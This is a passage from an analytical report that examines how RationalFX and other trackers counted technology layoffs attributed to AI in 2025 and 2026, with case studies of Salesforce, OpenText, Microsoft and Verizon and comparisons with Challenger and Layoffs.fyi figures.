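Salesforce does not appear to have said how many of the 4,000 it dismissed, how many it moved to other jobs and how many resigned. After the podcast, it told journalists that it was receiving fewer support cases and no longer needed to "actively backfill support engineer roles". It had also moved "hundreds of employees" into areas such as sales and professional services, according to its statement in UC Today's *AI Agents Slash 4,000 Salesforce Jobs*. In January 2026 Salesforce wrote that the support team had "shrunk through attrition and redeployment", without mentioning dismissals.

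In a later article, Salesforce described how the transfers worked. Some support engineers applied for jobs through an internal marketplace, while others moved in groups or took openings that matched their skills. One went from technical support to contract renewals, where she could help customers who were thinking of leaving because of technical problems. The January article described a manager who needed to double a team that checks the quality of the AI agents' answers and recruited from the support staff.

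If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000 people, more than 3,000 must have left the support team in some other way. Benioff said the team had about 9,000 people a year earlier, so attrition alone could explain those departures only if at least a third of the team resigned or retired within that year. That is possible, since turnover in customer support is often high, but it would be a lot for technical staff. At a rate of 13%, similar to TCS's, about 1,200 people would have left, and Salesforce would have had to dismiss roughly 1,800 to 2,600 others. Some of the 9,000 may also have been contractors.

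LatestLY, an Indian news site, reported in April 2026 that Salesforce had described the change as a planned redeployment of about 4,000 roles, mainly from support to sales. That figure is hard to reconcile with the "hundreds" in the company's own statements, and LatestLY noted that its report lacked official confirmation.

RationalFX therefore counted a fall in headcount as layoffs, as it did for Intel and Accenture. If Salesforce's account is complete, RationalFX should have counted no layoffs for this reduction, and the AI share of all layoffs falls from 28.5% to 27.3%. If Salesforce dismissed about 2,000 people, RationalFX's number is twice the correct one.

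### Reliability and hiring up to late 2026

Salesforce executives became more cautious about language models within a few months of Benioff's podcast appearance. Holmes and McLaughlin reported the change in December 2025 in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*. "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, as quoted in The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. She said the models were inherently random and tended to ignore specific instructions. Salesforce also had trouble with "drift", when an agent loses track of its task because a user asks about something else. As a result, the company was relying more on simple rule-based automation in Agentforce.

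According to Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Salesforce replied that it was an oversimplification to say it was losing trust in the models. Its description of Agentforce partly supports both accounts. The company still uses language models to interpret requests, but relies on fixed rules for actions where a mistake would matter.

The problems Parulekar described are a reason to be careful about Salesforce's claims of equal quality. In January the company said that customers were about as satisfied with the agents as with its employees. If employees were getting the harder cases, equal scores would not mean that the agents could have handled those cases equally well. Still, the problems don't show that the agents had failed to take over support work. A rule-based program can replace a support worker as well as a language model can, and the 63% resolution rate appeared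 a month after her remarks.

Salesforce does not appear to have reversed course as Klarna did, though some observers had expected it to. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, replaced 700 customer service workers with AI and then began hiring people again, as Salesforce recalled in January. In a notice to investors, Salesforce (2026) wrote that "agents and humans" were resolving the cases on its help site, and called this the future of every customer interaction.

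Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly called Intercom, whose AI agent answers support questions by chat, email and phone. Benioff said Fin would "complement Agentforce with powerful service agent capabilities". The purchase shows that Salesforce expected a lot from automated support. It may also mean that Agentforce was weaker than Fin's product in some respects.

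Salesforce has been hiring in other parts of the business. It said in January that it had hired thousands of people in 2025 and was adding thousands of jobs in sales and professional services, including engineers who build AI systems for customers. In September it was planning to increase hiring in the UK, according to *‘We remain true to our mission’* (Kelly, 2026). On 2 December Benioff said that customers were adopting and using its AI products at an accelerating rate, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Quarterly revenue rose 13% from a year earlier. It is unclear how many people worked in support by then.

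### Workday: money for AI

Workday makes software that companies use to manage their finances and staff. In February 2025 it announced that it would cut about 1,750 jobs, or 8.5% of its workforce. Chief executive Carl Eschenbach told employees that Workday was "prioritizing innovation investments like AI and platform development" and would look more critically at the returns on its other spending (*Changes to Position Workday for the Future*).

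Eschenbach described a cut to fund AI, combined with a general reorganisation. He wrote that demand for AI could bring Workday "a new era of growth", so he was treating AI as something to sell. He also wanted faster decisions and clearer responsibilities. He planned to keep hiring in "key strategic areas and locations", so some of the jobs may have moved to other countries. He did not say that AI would do the departing employees' work, or how much of the savings would go to AI.

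Fortune (2025) nevertheless called the cut one of the latest "AI-induced workforce layoffs" and grouped Workday with Salesforce and Klarna. A reader could easily conclude that Workday had replaced 1,750 people with software, although Fortune also reported that the company was redirecting money to AI.

Workday's count of its layoffs is sound. The company planned to tell as many of the affected employees as possible on the day of the announcement, and it offered those in the United States at least 12 weeks of pay. In countries where the law required consultation first, the process would take longer and could have changed the final number slightly.

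### OpenText: work "done with a machine"

OpenText is a Canadian company whose software helps large organisations store and manage documents and data. On 30 April 2025 it expanded its 2024 restructuring plan, increasing the planned net job cuts by 1,600 to about 2,000. OpenText (2025) attributed the costs of the expansion partly to "workforce reduction due to automation, centralization and simplification". It also said the plan would complete the integration of Micro Focus, a software company it had bought.

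Chief executive Mark Barrenechea made a much stronger claim about AI on the earnings call the next day. When an analyst asked how OpenText had decided on the size of the cut, he said the company had analysed which roles AI could take over, and that the work would still exist but would be "done with a machine via AI", according to MarketBeat's *Open Text Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. He named customer support, documentation, software testing and administrative work among the roles. He also said OpenText would hire people only for work AI could not do.

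This is a direct claim of replacement by AI, and Barrenechea was more specific about the jobs than most of the executives on RationalFX's list. He said OpenText could "already see productivity gains", but unlike Benioff he did not say how much work AI was doing. When another analyst asked for numbers on customers' use of OpenText's AI products, he talked about rising use inside the company and listed the reduction in expenses as one measure of progress. If the company was cutting jobs in anticipation of what AI would do, the cut isn't evidence that AI was already working.

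OpenText had other reasons to save money. Revenue was 13.3% lower than a year earlier, mostly because the company had sold a business, but it was still down 4.5% after adjusting for the sale. Barrenechea also blamed US tariffs for lost orders. He expected some of the savings to increase profit and some to fund AI and sales. OpenText sells AI "digital workers" to other companies, which gave him a reason to present his own company as an example.

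RationalFX's figure of 1,600 may undercount OpenText's layoffs. In an internal email quoted in BetaKit's *OpenText makes AI “number-one priority” as company slashes 1,600 jobs*, Barrenechea told employees that OpenText would cut about 1,600 people and "strategically add back 1,000". But finance chief Chadwick Westlake said on the call that the 1,600 was a net figure. That would mean the company was cutting about 2,600 jobs and creating 1,000 others, whereas the email, taken literally, means 1,600 cuts and a net reduction of only 600.

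Westlake's version fits the published totals better. A spokesperson told BetaKit that the 2024 plan had cut roughly 1,200 jobs and created 800, a net reduction of 400. Adding 1,600 to that gives the 2,000 that OpenText announced, while adding 600 gives only 1,000. The new jobs also weaken the case that AI replaced the workers, because OpenText wanted those jobs in "key locations" and people elsewhere may have taken over some of the work.

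The timing is less of a problem for OpenText than for HP. The company expected the savings to keep growing into fiscal 2027, but Barrenechea wrote in the email that it had already informed the "vast majority" of affected employees.

### Autodesk: a sales reorganisation

Autodesk makes design software for architects, engineers and manufacturers. On 27 February 2025 it announced it was cutting about 1,350 jobs, or 9% of its workforce. The chief executive gave three reasons in *Our message to employees about organizational changes* (Anagnost, 2025). The first was a reorganisation of sales and marketing. The second was that Autodesk was "shifting resources" to "accelerate investments" in AI, its technology platform and its cloud products. He also cited economic and political uncertainty.

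Andrew Anagnost connected the cut most clearly to sales. Autodesk had moved customers to subscriptions, begun billing them directly and let them do more for themselves online, which can reduce the need for sales staff without requiring AI. Anagnost wrote that the company had "long understood the need to drive more efficiency" after changing how customers bought its software. *Autodesk in 2025*, a Stanford business school case study (Joshi and Burgelman, 2025), also describes a sales overhaul that had taken several years.

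The cut was therefore a general reorganisation that also freed money for AI. Autodesk's revenue had risen by 12% to $1.64 billion in the latest quarter, according to TCT Magazine. Anagnost said the company was "reallocating internal resources" to cloud products and AI, but he did not say how much would go to each. Like Eschenbach, he did not claim that AI would do the work of the people who were leaving.

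RationalFX's phrase "due to AI implementation" fits the claims at Salesforce and OpenText. It also fits RationalFX analyst Alan Cohen's statement in African Eye Report that companies were eliminating support and administrative roles. The phrase is misleading for Workday and Autodesk, which were investing in AI products and did not explain how AI had made employees unnecessary.

### The four entries compared

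| Company | RationalFX's number | Stated reason | Kind of AI-attributed cut | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 4,000 | AI agents handle about half of support conversations | Replacement by AI | Fairly strong that AI took over support work; weak that Salesforce laid off 4,000 people |
| Workday | 1,750 | Investment in AI and a simpler organisation | Cut to fund AI, with a general reorganisation | Moderate for funding AI; none for replacement |
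| OpenText | 1,600 | Automation, centralisation and integration of an acquired company | Replacement by AI, with some funding of AI | Moderate; the chief executive named the roles but did not measure the work AI was doing |
| Autodesk | 1,350 | Sales reorganisation, then investment in AI and cloud products | General reorganisation that also funds AI | Weak that AI was the main reason; none for replacement |

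## Microsoft and Verizon: large cuts left off the AI list

RationalFX counted 19,215 layoffs at Microsoft and 15,000 at Verizon in 2025. Both companies cut more jobs than Amazon, the largest entry on the AI list at 14,000, but neither is among the ten that RationalFX named. Leaving out Verizon is easy to defend, because its new chief executive was cutting costs after the company lost customers. Microsoft's omission is harder to defend, because RationalFX itself had linked the company's largest round of layoffs to AI, and Microsoft's president had acknowledged that record capital spending put pressure on staff costs. Adding Microsoft would raise the AI share from 28.5% to 36.4%.

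### Microsoft's rounds in 2025

Microsoft did not publish a total for the year. The table compares the reported size of each round with the number RationalFX seems to have used.

| Round | Reported size | RationalFX's apparent number |
|---|---:|---:|
| January, for poor performance | about 2,000 | 2,000 |
| May | about 6,000 | 6,840 |
| June | 300 | 300 |
| July | about 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Unexplained | – | 1,075 |
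| **Total** | **about 17,300** | **19,215** |

The May difference comes from rounding. *Xbox CEO says latest job cuts ‘follow Microsoft’s lead’* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Microsoft cut "nearly 3%" of its staff, and exactly 3% of its last published headcount of 228,000 is 6,840. RationalFX first calculated the January round the same way. Its early figure, reported in ITPro's *Tech layoffs have already topped 26,000 in 2025* (2025), was 2,280, or 1% of 228,000, and it later lowered this to about 2,000.

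Most of the unexplained 1,075 may be a double count. RationalFX's Microsoft entry rose from 8,840 in its June release to 19,175 in late July, about 1,035 more than the June and July rounds account for. On 2 July Microsoft notified Washington State that it was laying off 830 workers tied to its headquarters. The company-wide figure of 9,000 already included those workers, so RationalFX counted them twice if it added the notice to that figure.

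News reports usually put Microsoft's total at 15,000, as *Microsoft lays off 9,000 in AI drive* (Edwards, 2025) does. That number covers the May and July rounds but excludes the January dismissals for poor performance, which may not count as layoffs. Without those dismissals, the best estimate is about 15,300, or 3,900 fewer than RationalFX counted.

The 20,009 in RationalFX's early January release is probably a total for Amazon that someone left under Microsoft's name. ChannelNews' *AI Sparks Massive Layoffs In the Profitable Tech Sector* (2026) supports this explanation. It used RationalFX's data and ranked Amazon second for 2025 with 19,555, which would be wrong if Microsoft had 20,009. (It also put Nvidia first, presumably a slip for Intel.)

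The layoffs barely changed Microsoft's size. The company publishes its headcount only for the end of each June, so there is no figure for December 2025. It employed about 223,000 people in June 2026, only 5,000 fewer than two years earlier, so it must have hired at least 10,000 people in that time, on top of replacing everyone who resigned or retired. Subtracting headcounts, as RationalFX did for Intel, would have missed most of the layoffs.

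### The reasons Microsoft gave

In July Microsoft attributed the cuts to "organizational changes necessary to best position the company and teams for success", without mentioning AI. Finance chief Amy Hood had told investors in April that the company was "reducing layers with fewer managers". Phil Spencer, who ran the Xbox games business, gave his staff the same reason. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, thought Microsoft had hired too many people over the years and was now cutting its slower-growing businesses.

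RationalFX wrote in its summer report, published by Electronics Media, that Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella had called the July layoffs "necessary" for the AI transformation he envisioned. It gave no source for the quotation. The word appears in the company's statement, which was about organisation, but not in Nadella's 24 July memo to staff.

The memo does connect AI with the reorganisation, though less directly. Nadella (2025), in *Recommitting to our why, what, and how*, named "AI transformation" as one of three priorities and wrote that the shift to AI was changing "how we are structured". He also acknowledged that layoffs seemed at odds with Microsoft's success, record capital spending and "relatively unchanged" headcount. TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO says job cuts have been weighing on him* (2025) went further, calling the cuts "AI-induced" and attributing them largely to efficiency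 gains.

Some evidence does point to replacement by AI. Most of the nearly 2,000 people Microsoft laid off around Seattle in May were software engineers and product managers. Nadella had said earlier in the year that software was writing "maybe 20, 30%" of the code in some projects. But writing a quarter of the code isn't necessarily a quarter of an engineer's work, which also includes design, testing and fixing bugs.

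Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told reporters in July that efficiency gains from AI were "not a predominant factor" in the layoffs, according to GeekWire. In an interview afterwards, he acknowledged that rising capital spending had created pressure to hold down operating costs, which he said are "more about the number of employees than anything else" in technology companies.

Thurrott's *Yes, AI is to Blame for the Microsoft Layoffs* treated this as an implicit admission that AI was behind the cuts. That is fair if "behind" includes cutting jobs to fund AI, because most of the extra spending went to AI infrastructure. Smith's remark is better evidence of a cut to fund AI than anything Amazon's executives said about their 14,000 job cuts, but he did not say how many jobs Microsoft would have kept if it had spent less.

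When Microsoft cut about 4,800 more jobs in July 2026, it again denied that AI was replacing its staff, although its personnel chief wrote that AI could now automate some everyday tasks (Coleman, in *The latest in our company transformation*).

### Can job cuts pay for data centres?

The argument that companies cut staff to fund AI does not depend on what AI can do. A company commits to buying chips and building data centres. The spending uses cash immediately and reduces profit over the following years. Investors still expect good profits, so managers look for costs they can cut quickly. In a software company, the largest of these is usually pay.

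In *Tech layoffs 2025*, Lutz (2025) attributed this view to the venture capitalist Deedy Das and the technology commentator Wes Roth, who said the cuts were about "restructuring to fund AI initiatives". RationalFX analyst Alan Cohen made a similar argument in January 2026.

TechRadar objected that layoffs may save only a small part of what Microsoft was spending. Microsoft's capital spending was about $80 billion in the fiscal year ending in June 2025. If each job cost $300,000 a year, the same assumption as for Amazon, cutting 15,000 jobs would save $4.5 billion a year, or 5.6% of that spending. Microsoft would have had to cut about 267,000 jobs, more than it had, to save the full $80 billion.

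This comparison makes the savings look too small in one respect. A company does not subtract the whole price of a server from its profit in the year it buys it. It spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the server, and the amount for each year is called depreciation:

*share of depreciation covered = (jobs cut × yearly cost per job) / (capital spending / years of use)*

If everything Microsoft bought lasted six years, the $80 billion would reduce profit by about $13.3 billion a year. Savings of $4.5 billion would cover 34% of that, enough to make a visible difference to the company's results. (Buildings last longer than chips, so the true depreciation would be spread less evenly.)

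But Microsoft buys more equipment every year. If it spent $80 billion annually, depreciation would rise by $13.3 billion a year until it reached $80 billion in the sixth year, when the same job cuts would again cover only 5.6% of it. Spending has since grown. The Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, listed sustained capital spending of more than $100 billion as a risk to Microsoft's profit margins because much of the money was going into short-lived equipment.

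Hiring is a bigger problem for the argument, because the $4.5 billion saving depends on Microsoft leaving the jobs empty, and its headcount fell by only 5,000 in two years. At the same cost per job, that would save $1.5 billion a year, less than 2% of $80 billion. The savings could be larger if the new employees earned less, but Nadella wrote that some talent was being rewarded "at levels never seen before", and GeekWire (2025) cited a count of more than 24 people Microsoft had hired from Google DeepMind in six months.

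Microsoft's layoffs therefore can't have paid for much of its data-centre programme. They could have paid for AI engineers and reduced the effect of the spending on profits for a year or two. This is compatible with Smith's account, since he spoke of pressure on costs and did not claim that the savings would cover the spending. Microsoft was not short of money either, as it made a net profit of $25.8 billion in the first three months of 2025.

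### Verizon: 15,000 reported, 13,000 announced

RationalFX's entry for Verizon matches a press report from before the company announced the cuts. The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-November that Verizon planned to lay off about 15,000 people, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg's *Verizon Weighs Up to 20,000 Layoffs as New CEO Takes Charge* (2025) gave a range of 15,000 to 20,000, with talks on the number still continuing.

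On 20 November, chief executive Dan Schulman told employees that Verizon would begin cutting "more than 13,000" jobs, about 13% of the workforce according to CBS News' *Verizon CEO Dan Schulman says the company is cutting 13,000 jobs* (2025). RationalFX still listed 15,000 six days later. The higher number may turn out to be right, since Schulman said "more than", but in November the company had confirmed only the lower one.

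Verizon's headcount fell by 10,300 in the last three months of 2025, to 89,900, according to figures from the trade publication Light Reading that IEEE ComSoc republished. The fall is smaller than the announced cut, probably because some people had not yet left by the end of December, although hiring and resignations also affect the headcount.

Retail TouchPoints' *Verizon Cost-Cutting to Eliminate 13,000 Jobs, See 179 Stores Converted* (2025) reported that Verizon also planned to turn 179 of its own shops into franchises. Shop workers who moved to a franchise owner would leave Verizon's headcount without necessarily losing their jobs. It is unclear whether the 13,000 job cuts include any of these workers.

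Schulman took over in October, after Verizon had been losing phone customers to its rivals. He soon told investors that cost reductions would be "a way of life" (Paoli, 2025, *Verizon will cut about 15,000 jobs*). In his November letter, *Building a stronger Verizon* (2025), Schulman gave two main reasons for the cuts. He wrote that Verizon's costs limited what it could invest in better offers for customers, and that its operations were too complicated. The company would also spend much less on outside labour.

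The letter mentions AI only in describing a $20 million fund to retrain departing employees for "the age of AI", or about $1,500 for each of the 13,000. Schulman planned to use AI to tailor marketing and reduce costs, according to IEEE ComSoc's *New Verizon CEO Dan Schulman to overhaul strategy*, but he did not say that it had made any of these jobs unnecessary. Verizon said the cuts were not directly tied to a move towards AI, according to Particle News' *Verizon’s More Than 13,000 Job Cuts Prompt Open Letter*, which cited Reuters.

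American telephone companies were also shrinking long before chatbots appeared. Verizon's rival AT&T had as many as 280,000 employees in 2017, including those of Time Warner, a media company it was buying. By the end of 2025 it had 133,000, about 8,000 fewer than a year earlier. Verizon's cuts fit this pattern, so RationalFX had good reason to keep them off the AI list.

### Whether RationalFX applied one rule

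Since RationalFX's rule for the AI label is unknown, the table compares its list with three rules it might have used.

| Possible rule | Microsoft | Verizon | Conflict with the published list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company named AI as a reason when announcing the cut | No | No | IBM is on the list, although it did not announce the 9,000 cuts |
| Software took over the work | Some indirect evidence | No evidence | Amazon, Workday and Autodesk are on the list |
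| The company was reorganising around AI or moving money to it | Yes | Weak case | Microsoft is missing |

The rule about company announcements comes closest to explaining why Microsoft is missing. Amazon's memo mentioned AI as a reason to become leaner, while Microsoft's official statement did not mention it. But RationalFX did not follow that rule for IBM. In a September release carried by ITEdgeNews, RationalFX attributed IBM's job cuts to automation and gave the example of AI handling employees' HR questions. By that reasoning, Microsoft's use of AI to write code should have counted too.

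RationalFX also changed its explanation of Microsoft's cuts, although the cuts themselves had not changed. In the summer, it linked the July round to AI. In September, it cited organisational changes and fewer layers of management, and in October it described a pivot towards AI and cloud services.

Cohen's comments in January make the omission even stranger. In the release published by African Eye Report, he said the AI-driven layoffs were happening "alongside strong financial performance" and that companies were eliminating middle management. Few companies fit that description better than Microsoft, so either his definition was too broad or RationalFX's list was incomplete.

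### How much one decision changes the AI share

Moving a company onto or off the AI list changes the AI count but not the total, which includes the company's layoffs either way. The table uses RationalFX's entries and its total of 244,851.

| Cuts attributed to AI | AI count | AI share |
|---|---:|---:|
| RationalFX's published list | 69,840 | 28.5% |
| Without Amazon's 14,000 | 55,840 | 22.8% |
| With Microsoft's July round | 78,840 | 32.2% |
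| With all of Microsoft's cuts | 89,055 | 36.4% |
| With all of Microsoft's cuts, without Amazon's 14,000 | 75,055 | 30.7% |
| With all of Microsoft's and Verizon's cuts | 104,055 | 42.5% |

These results assume that the published count of AI-attributed layoffs includes none at Microsoft or Verizon. RationalFX named only the ten companies with the most such layoffs, so it could have attributed up to 1,350 layoffs at either company to AI without listing that company. Including 1,350 layoffs would change the results by about half a percentage point for each company.

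The share ranges from 22.8% if the AI list includes neither Amazon nor Microsoft to 36.4% if it includes both. Each 2,449 layoffs that RationalFX adds to or removes from the list changes the share by one percentage point. Errors in the size of an entry matter less. If Microsoft's entry were 15,300 layoffs instead of 19,215, the share including Microsoft would be 35.3%, about one point lower.

Adding Microsoft to the AI list and removing Amazon gives a share of 30.7%, close to the published one, because the two changes largely cancel out. But together they reclassify 33,215 layoffs.

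## Other counts of technology layoffs in 2025 and 2026

RationalFX counted 244,851 technology layoffs in 2025, which is about twice the total from Layoffs.fyi and within 1% of the total from the job portal TrueUp. The match with TrueUp does little to confirm the number, because RationalFX built its count on TrueUp's data. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that counts job cuts announced by US-based employers, recorded about 155,000 in technology. The trackers' totals were closer together in 2026, partly because a few very large American companies made many of the cuts.

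### What each counter includes

| Counter | What it counts | Coverage | Sources | 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| RationalFX | Layoffs, including planned ones | Technology companies worldwide | TrueUp, Layoffs.fyi, TechCrunch, WARN notices | 244,851 |
| TrueUp | Layoffs and announced cuts | Technology companies worldwide | Reports and announcements of layoffs | about 246,000 |
| Layoffs.fyi | Layoffs | Technology companies and startups worldwide | Company and press reports, readers' tips | 124,201 |
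| Challenger | Announced job cuts | US-based technology employers | Announcements, state data on mass layoffs | 155,445 |

Roger Lee, a startup founder, has run Layoffs.fyi since 2020. On its *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker*, he asks visitors to report layoffs he has missed. Late additions are normal for such trackers. His 2025 count was 122,549 layoffs at 257 companies in December and later rose to 124,201 at 271 companies.

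TrueUp's 2025 total comes from CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026). *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) warns that TrueUp's numbers include announced reductions and cover all kinds of jobs at technology companies, not just technical ones. The total would therefore include a sales manager laid off by Microsoft but not a programmer laid off by a carmaker, although CFO Brew noted that General Motors had just cut hundreds of IT jobs.

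Challenger sells outplacement services, which help dismissed employees find new work. The exchange operator CME Group describes Challenger's monthly report as a count of corporate layoff announcements, and gives 155,445 for technology in 2025. A figure of about 154,000 also circulates, but it covers only January to November.

Challenger's technology category is narrower than RationalFX's. Challenger sorts employers into 30 industries, with separate categories for financial technology, media and retail. Verizon must also be in another category, because Challenger recorded only 12,377 technology cuts in November 2025, according to Deseret News (2025), and Verizon alone announced more than 13,000 that month.

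Challenger's method resembles RationalFX's in other ways. It seems to count all the cuts in a plan when the company announces it, and to assign them to the state where the company has its head office. In November 2026 Procter & Gamble, a consumer-goods company based in Ohio, said it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts in consumer products for that month, the most since at least 2012, and 15,790 cuts in Ohio, up from 1,380 a year earlier. New York had 19,756 cuts in November 2025, the month of Verizon's announcement.

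Without Verizon, RationalFX's count for American companies would be 155,630, only 185 more than Challenger's technology total. This is probably a coincidence, because RationalFX's number would still include about 19,400 Intel layoffs that probably never happened and layoffs at companies, such as Wayfair, that Challenger would probably class as retailers.

### Why TrueUp agrees with RationalFX and Layoffs.fyi does not

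A count that starts with a long list and adds missing layoffs from shorter ones will usually end up near the long list's total, so any error in TrueUp's data could also appear in RationalFX's total. But the two counts don't match in every entry. CFO Brew, writing about TrueUp's data, put Oracle's March 2026 cuts at 30,000 jobs, while RationalFX counted 25,254.

RationalFX's 2025 total is 120,650 higher than Lee's later total. Part of the gap may come from the number of companies, since RationalFX listed 220 in the United States alone and Lee listed 271 worldwide. But the large entries explain more of it. RationalFX's numbers for Intel, Amazon, Microsoft, Verizon, TCS, Accenture, Panasonic and IBM add up to 129,670, more than Lee counted at all 271 companies, so he must have used smaller numbers for some of the eight or left some out.

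A list published by Index.dev (2026), a recruitment site, suggests where the counts differ. It is unclear whose count the list uses, but at least part of it probably comes from Layoffs.fyi, because it includes a single Intel announcement of 22,000 layoffs, the number journalists took from that site.

| Company | RationalFX | Index.dev's list | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Intel | 33,900 | 27,159 | 6,741 |
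| Amazon | 19,555 | 14,709 | 4,846 |
| Microsoft | 19,215 | 15,387 | 3,828 |
| Verizon | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | **87,670** | **72,255** | **15,415** |

The Microsoft number is close to the corrected estimate of 15,300. For Amazon, the list includes about 700 layoffs beyond the October cut, compared with RationalFX's 5,555.

If these are Lee's numbers, the four companies explain only 13% of the gap. Most of the rest would have to come from companies further down RationalFX's ranking, possibly hardware companies. Index.dev gives 31,658 layoffs for the whole hardware industry. If that total includes Intel's 27,159, only 4,499 remain for every other hardware company. That is too few to include Panasonic's 10,000, HP's 6,000 or STMicroelectronics' 5,000, all of which RationalFX counted in full.

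The lower total wasn't necessarily compiled more carefully. Its figure of 27,159 for Intel is 5,159 more than the April plan, and WARN notices list roughly 5,800 Intel layoffs for the year. Whoever compiled the list may have counted some layoffs twice by adding notices to the plan that already included them. Even the 22,000 from Layoffs.fyi is well above the number Intel probably laid off, about 14,500. But leaving out large foreign companies would make a worldwide total too low, whatever the errors in the Intel figure.

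### What official statistics can add

The US government estimates dismissals by industry but does not count technology layoffs separately. For its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks a sample of employers each month how many people they hired and how many left. The survey's "layoffs and discharges" category covers everyone whose employer ended the job, including people fired for misconduct and temporary workers whose jobs finished. Dismissals are counted when people leave, so the figures exclude layoffs that have been announced but not carried out.

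The sector closest to technology is called information. It includes software publishers, telephone companies, data-hosting businesses and web search companies, as well as newspapers, broadcasters and film studios. It leaves out several kinds of work that RationalFX counts:

- making chips and computers, which belongs to manufacturing
- selling goods online, which belongs to retail
- designing and running computer systems for clients, which belongs to professional and business services.

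BLS classifies each workplace by its main activity, so a single company can appear in several sectors. Most of Verizon would be in the information sector, but Intel's factories, Amazon's online shop and most of Accenture would be outside it. An information-sector total could therefore be higher or lower than RationalFX's American count even if both were correct.

The announced cuts are small next to the ordinary dismissals counted in JOLTS. US employers in professional and business services laid off or discharged 527,000 people in March 2026, according to CFO Brew, more than twice RationalFX's worldwide total for all of 2025. Many of those people did not work in technology, because the sector also includes law firms, cleaning companies and temporary staffing agencies.

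BLS also publishes employment by industry, which Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) uses to trace long-term shifts between industries. Like a company's headcount, those figures don't show how many people were dismissed.

### Did layoffs fall in 2025?

RationalFX's total fell 13%, from 280,991 in 2024 to 244,851 in 2025. Layoffs.fyi's fell 19%, from 152,922 to 124,201. If RationalFX had entered 14,500 for Intel in 2025, its total would have fallen 20%, close to the Layoffs.fyi decline, though RationalFX's 2024 entries may also need correcting.

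By contrast, Challenger's count of cuts announced by technology employers rose 17%, from 130,701 in the first eleven months of 2024 to 153,536 in the same months of 2025. Challenger focuses on the United States, which could explain some of the difference if layoffs rose there and fell elsewhere. But the fall elsewhere would have had to be steep. If RationalFX's American count had also risen by 17%, its count for other countries would have dropped by 45%, from about 135,000 to 74,221. Differences in which companies each counter classes as technology, and in when it records a planned layoff, probably matter too.

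Worldwide layoffs have therefore probably fallen. RationalFX uses Layoffs.fyi as a source, so the two falling totals are not fully independent evidence.

### The AI counts for 2025

Challenger, Gray & Christmas began recording AI as a reason for job cuts in 2023. Its *Challenger Report* (2025) gives 54,694 cuts attributed to AI from January to November 2025, and the firm's later totals imply another 142 in December. That makes 54,836 for the year, compared with RationalFX's 69,840.

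The two numbers are similar but cover different people. Challenger counts job cuts in all American industries for which the employer cited AI, while RationalFX counts AI-attributed layoffs at technology companies worldwide. At least 24,600 of the RationalFX layoffs were at TCS, Accenture and OpenText, which have their head offices outside the United States, leaving at most 45,240 at American technology companies.

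The shares differ far more than the counts because Challenger divides by a much larger total. US employers announced about 1.2 million job cuts in 2025, including 308,167 in government, and attributed about 4.5% of them to AI. AI's share of technology cuts was at most 35%, which assumes that technology employers made all of Challenger's AI-attributed cuts. The share would be lower if employers in other industries also cited AI.

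Layoffs.fyi has the clearest definition of an AI layoff. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes layoffs "that the company or press attributed to AI". Its total combines jobs replaced by AI, jobs cut to fund AI spending, and jobs lost because AI disrupted the company's business. Lee gives a source for each entry, so readers can check the label and exclude companies if they disagree with it.

Challenger's AI count also includes job cuts in which AI did not take over the work. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in a May 2026 statement quoted by CFO Brew that whether or not individual jobs were being replaced by AI, "the money for those roles is".

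### RationalFX's 2026 count and TradingPlatforms

*Oracle and Amazon's AI spending spree coincides with 80,000 global tech layoffs* (ITEdgeNews, 2026) gives RationalFX's latest available total, 78,557 layoffs from January to March 2026. RationalFX linked 37,638 of them, or 48%, to AI. Oracle, a database and cloud company, accounts for 25,254 of the layoffs, and RationalFX called all of those AI-driven. Without Oracle, the AI share for the quarter would be 23%, lower than the share RationalFX attributed to AI for 2025.

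RationalFX also forecast 318,592 layoffs for the year, again using a daily average. This assumes that cuts as large as Oracle's will continue at the same rate.

From April, similar releases appeared under the name TradingPlatforms, which HR Dive (2026) describes as a "U.K. broker connection firm". TradingPlatforms and RationalFX use the same sources, and many of their numbers are identical. In Oman Observer's *AI layoffs in the tech industry surge past 39,000 in 2026* (2026), TradingPlatforms gives 4,450 layoffs for Australia, 1,938 for Sweden and 1,196 for Singapore, the same numbers as RationalFX. Later in April, in African Eye Report's *Tech Sector Layoffs Nearing 100K in the first 4 Months* (2026), it named the same ten companies as RationalFX, with new numbers only for Amazon and Meta.

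Both firms also end their releases with nearly the same sentences about layoff announcements, WARN notices and independent reports, then offer a dataset on Google Drive in exchange for a link. They quote different analysts, Alan Cohen for RationalFX and Stanislava Savisheva for TradingPlatforms.

Shared sources could explain the matching company entries, but not the matching text. The firms may have a common owner or use the same researchers or publicity agency, or one may have copied the other. No ownership link is established, but the similarities are strong enough to treat the two as one series rather than two independent counts.

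TradingPlatforms gave a more specific reason than RationalFX for counting Oracle's layoffs as AI-related. In the April text that Oman Observer published, it said that AI had not replaced the workers on a large scale and that Oracle was cutting costs to pay for AI infrastructure. By that account, two thirds of RationalFX's AI count for the first quarter came from one company cutting jobs to fund AI.

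TradingPlatforms also changed which layoffs it attributed to AI during 2026. In late April it linked 47,088 layoffs to AI, including 25,254 at Oracle and 8,900 at Meta. That left 12,934 for all other companies, so Amazon's 16,600 layoffs can't have been among them. Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026) reported that by July TradingPlatforms was attributing 17,094 Amazon layoffs to AI, and mentioned Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy's forecast about AI and corporate jobs. Jassy made that forecast in June 2025, so it can't explain why the label changed between April and July 2026.

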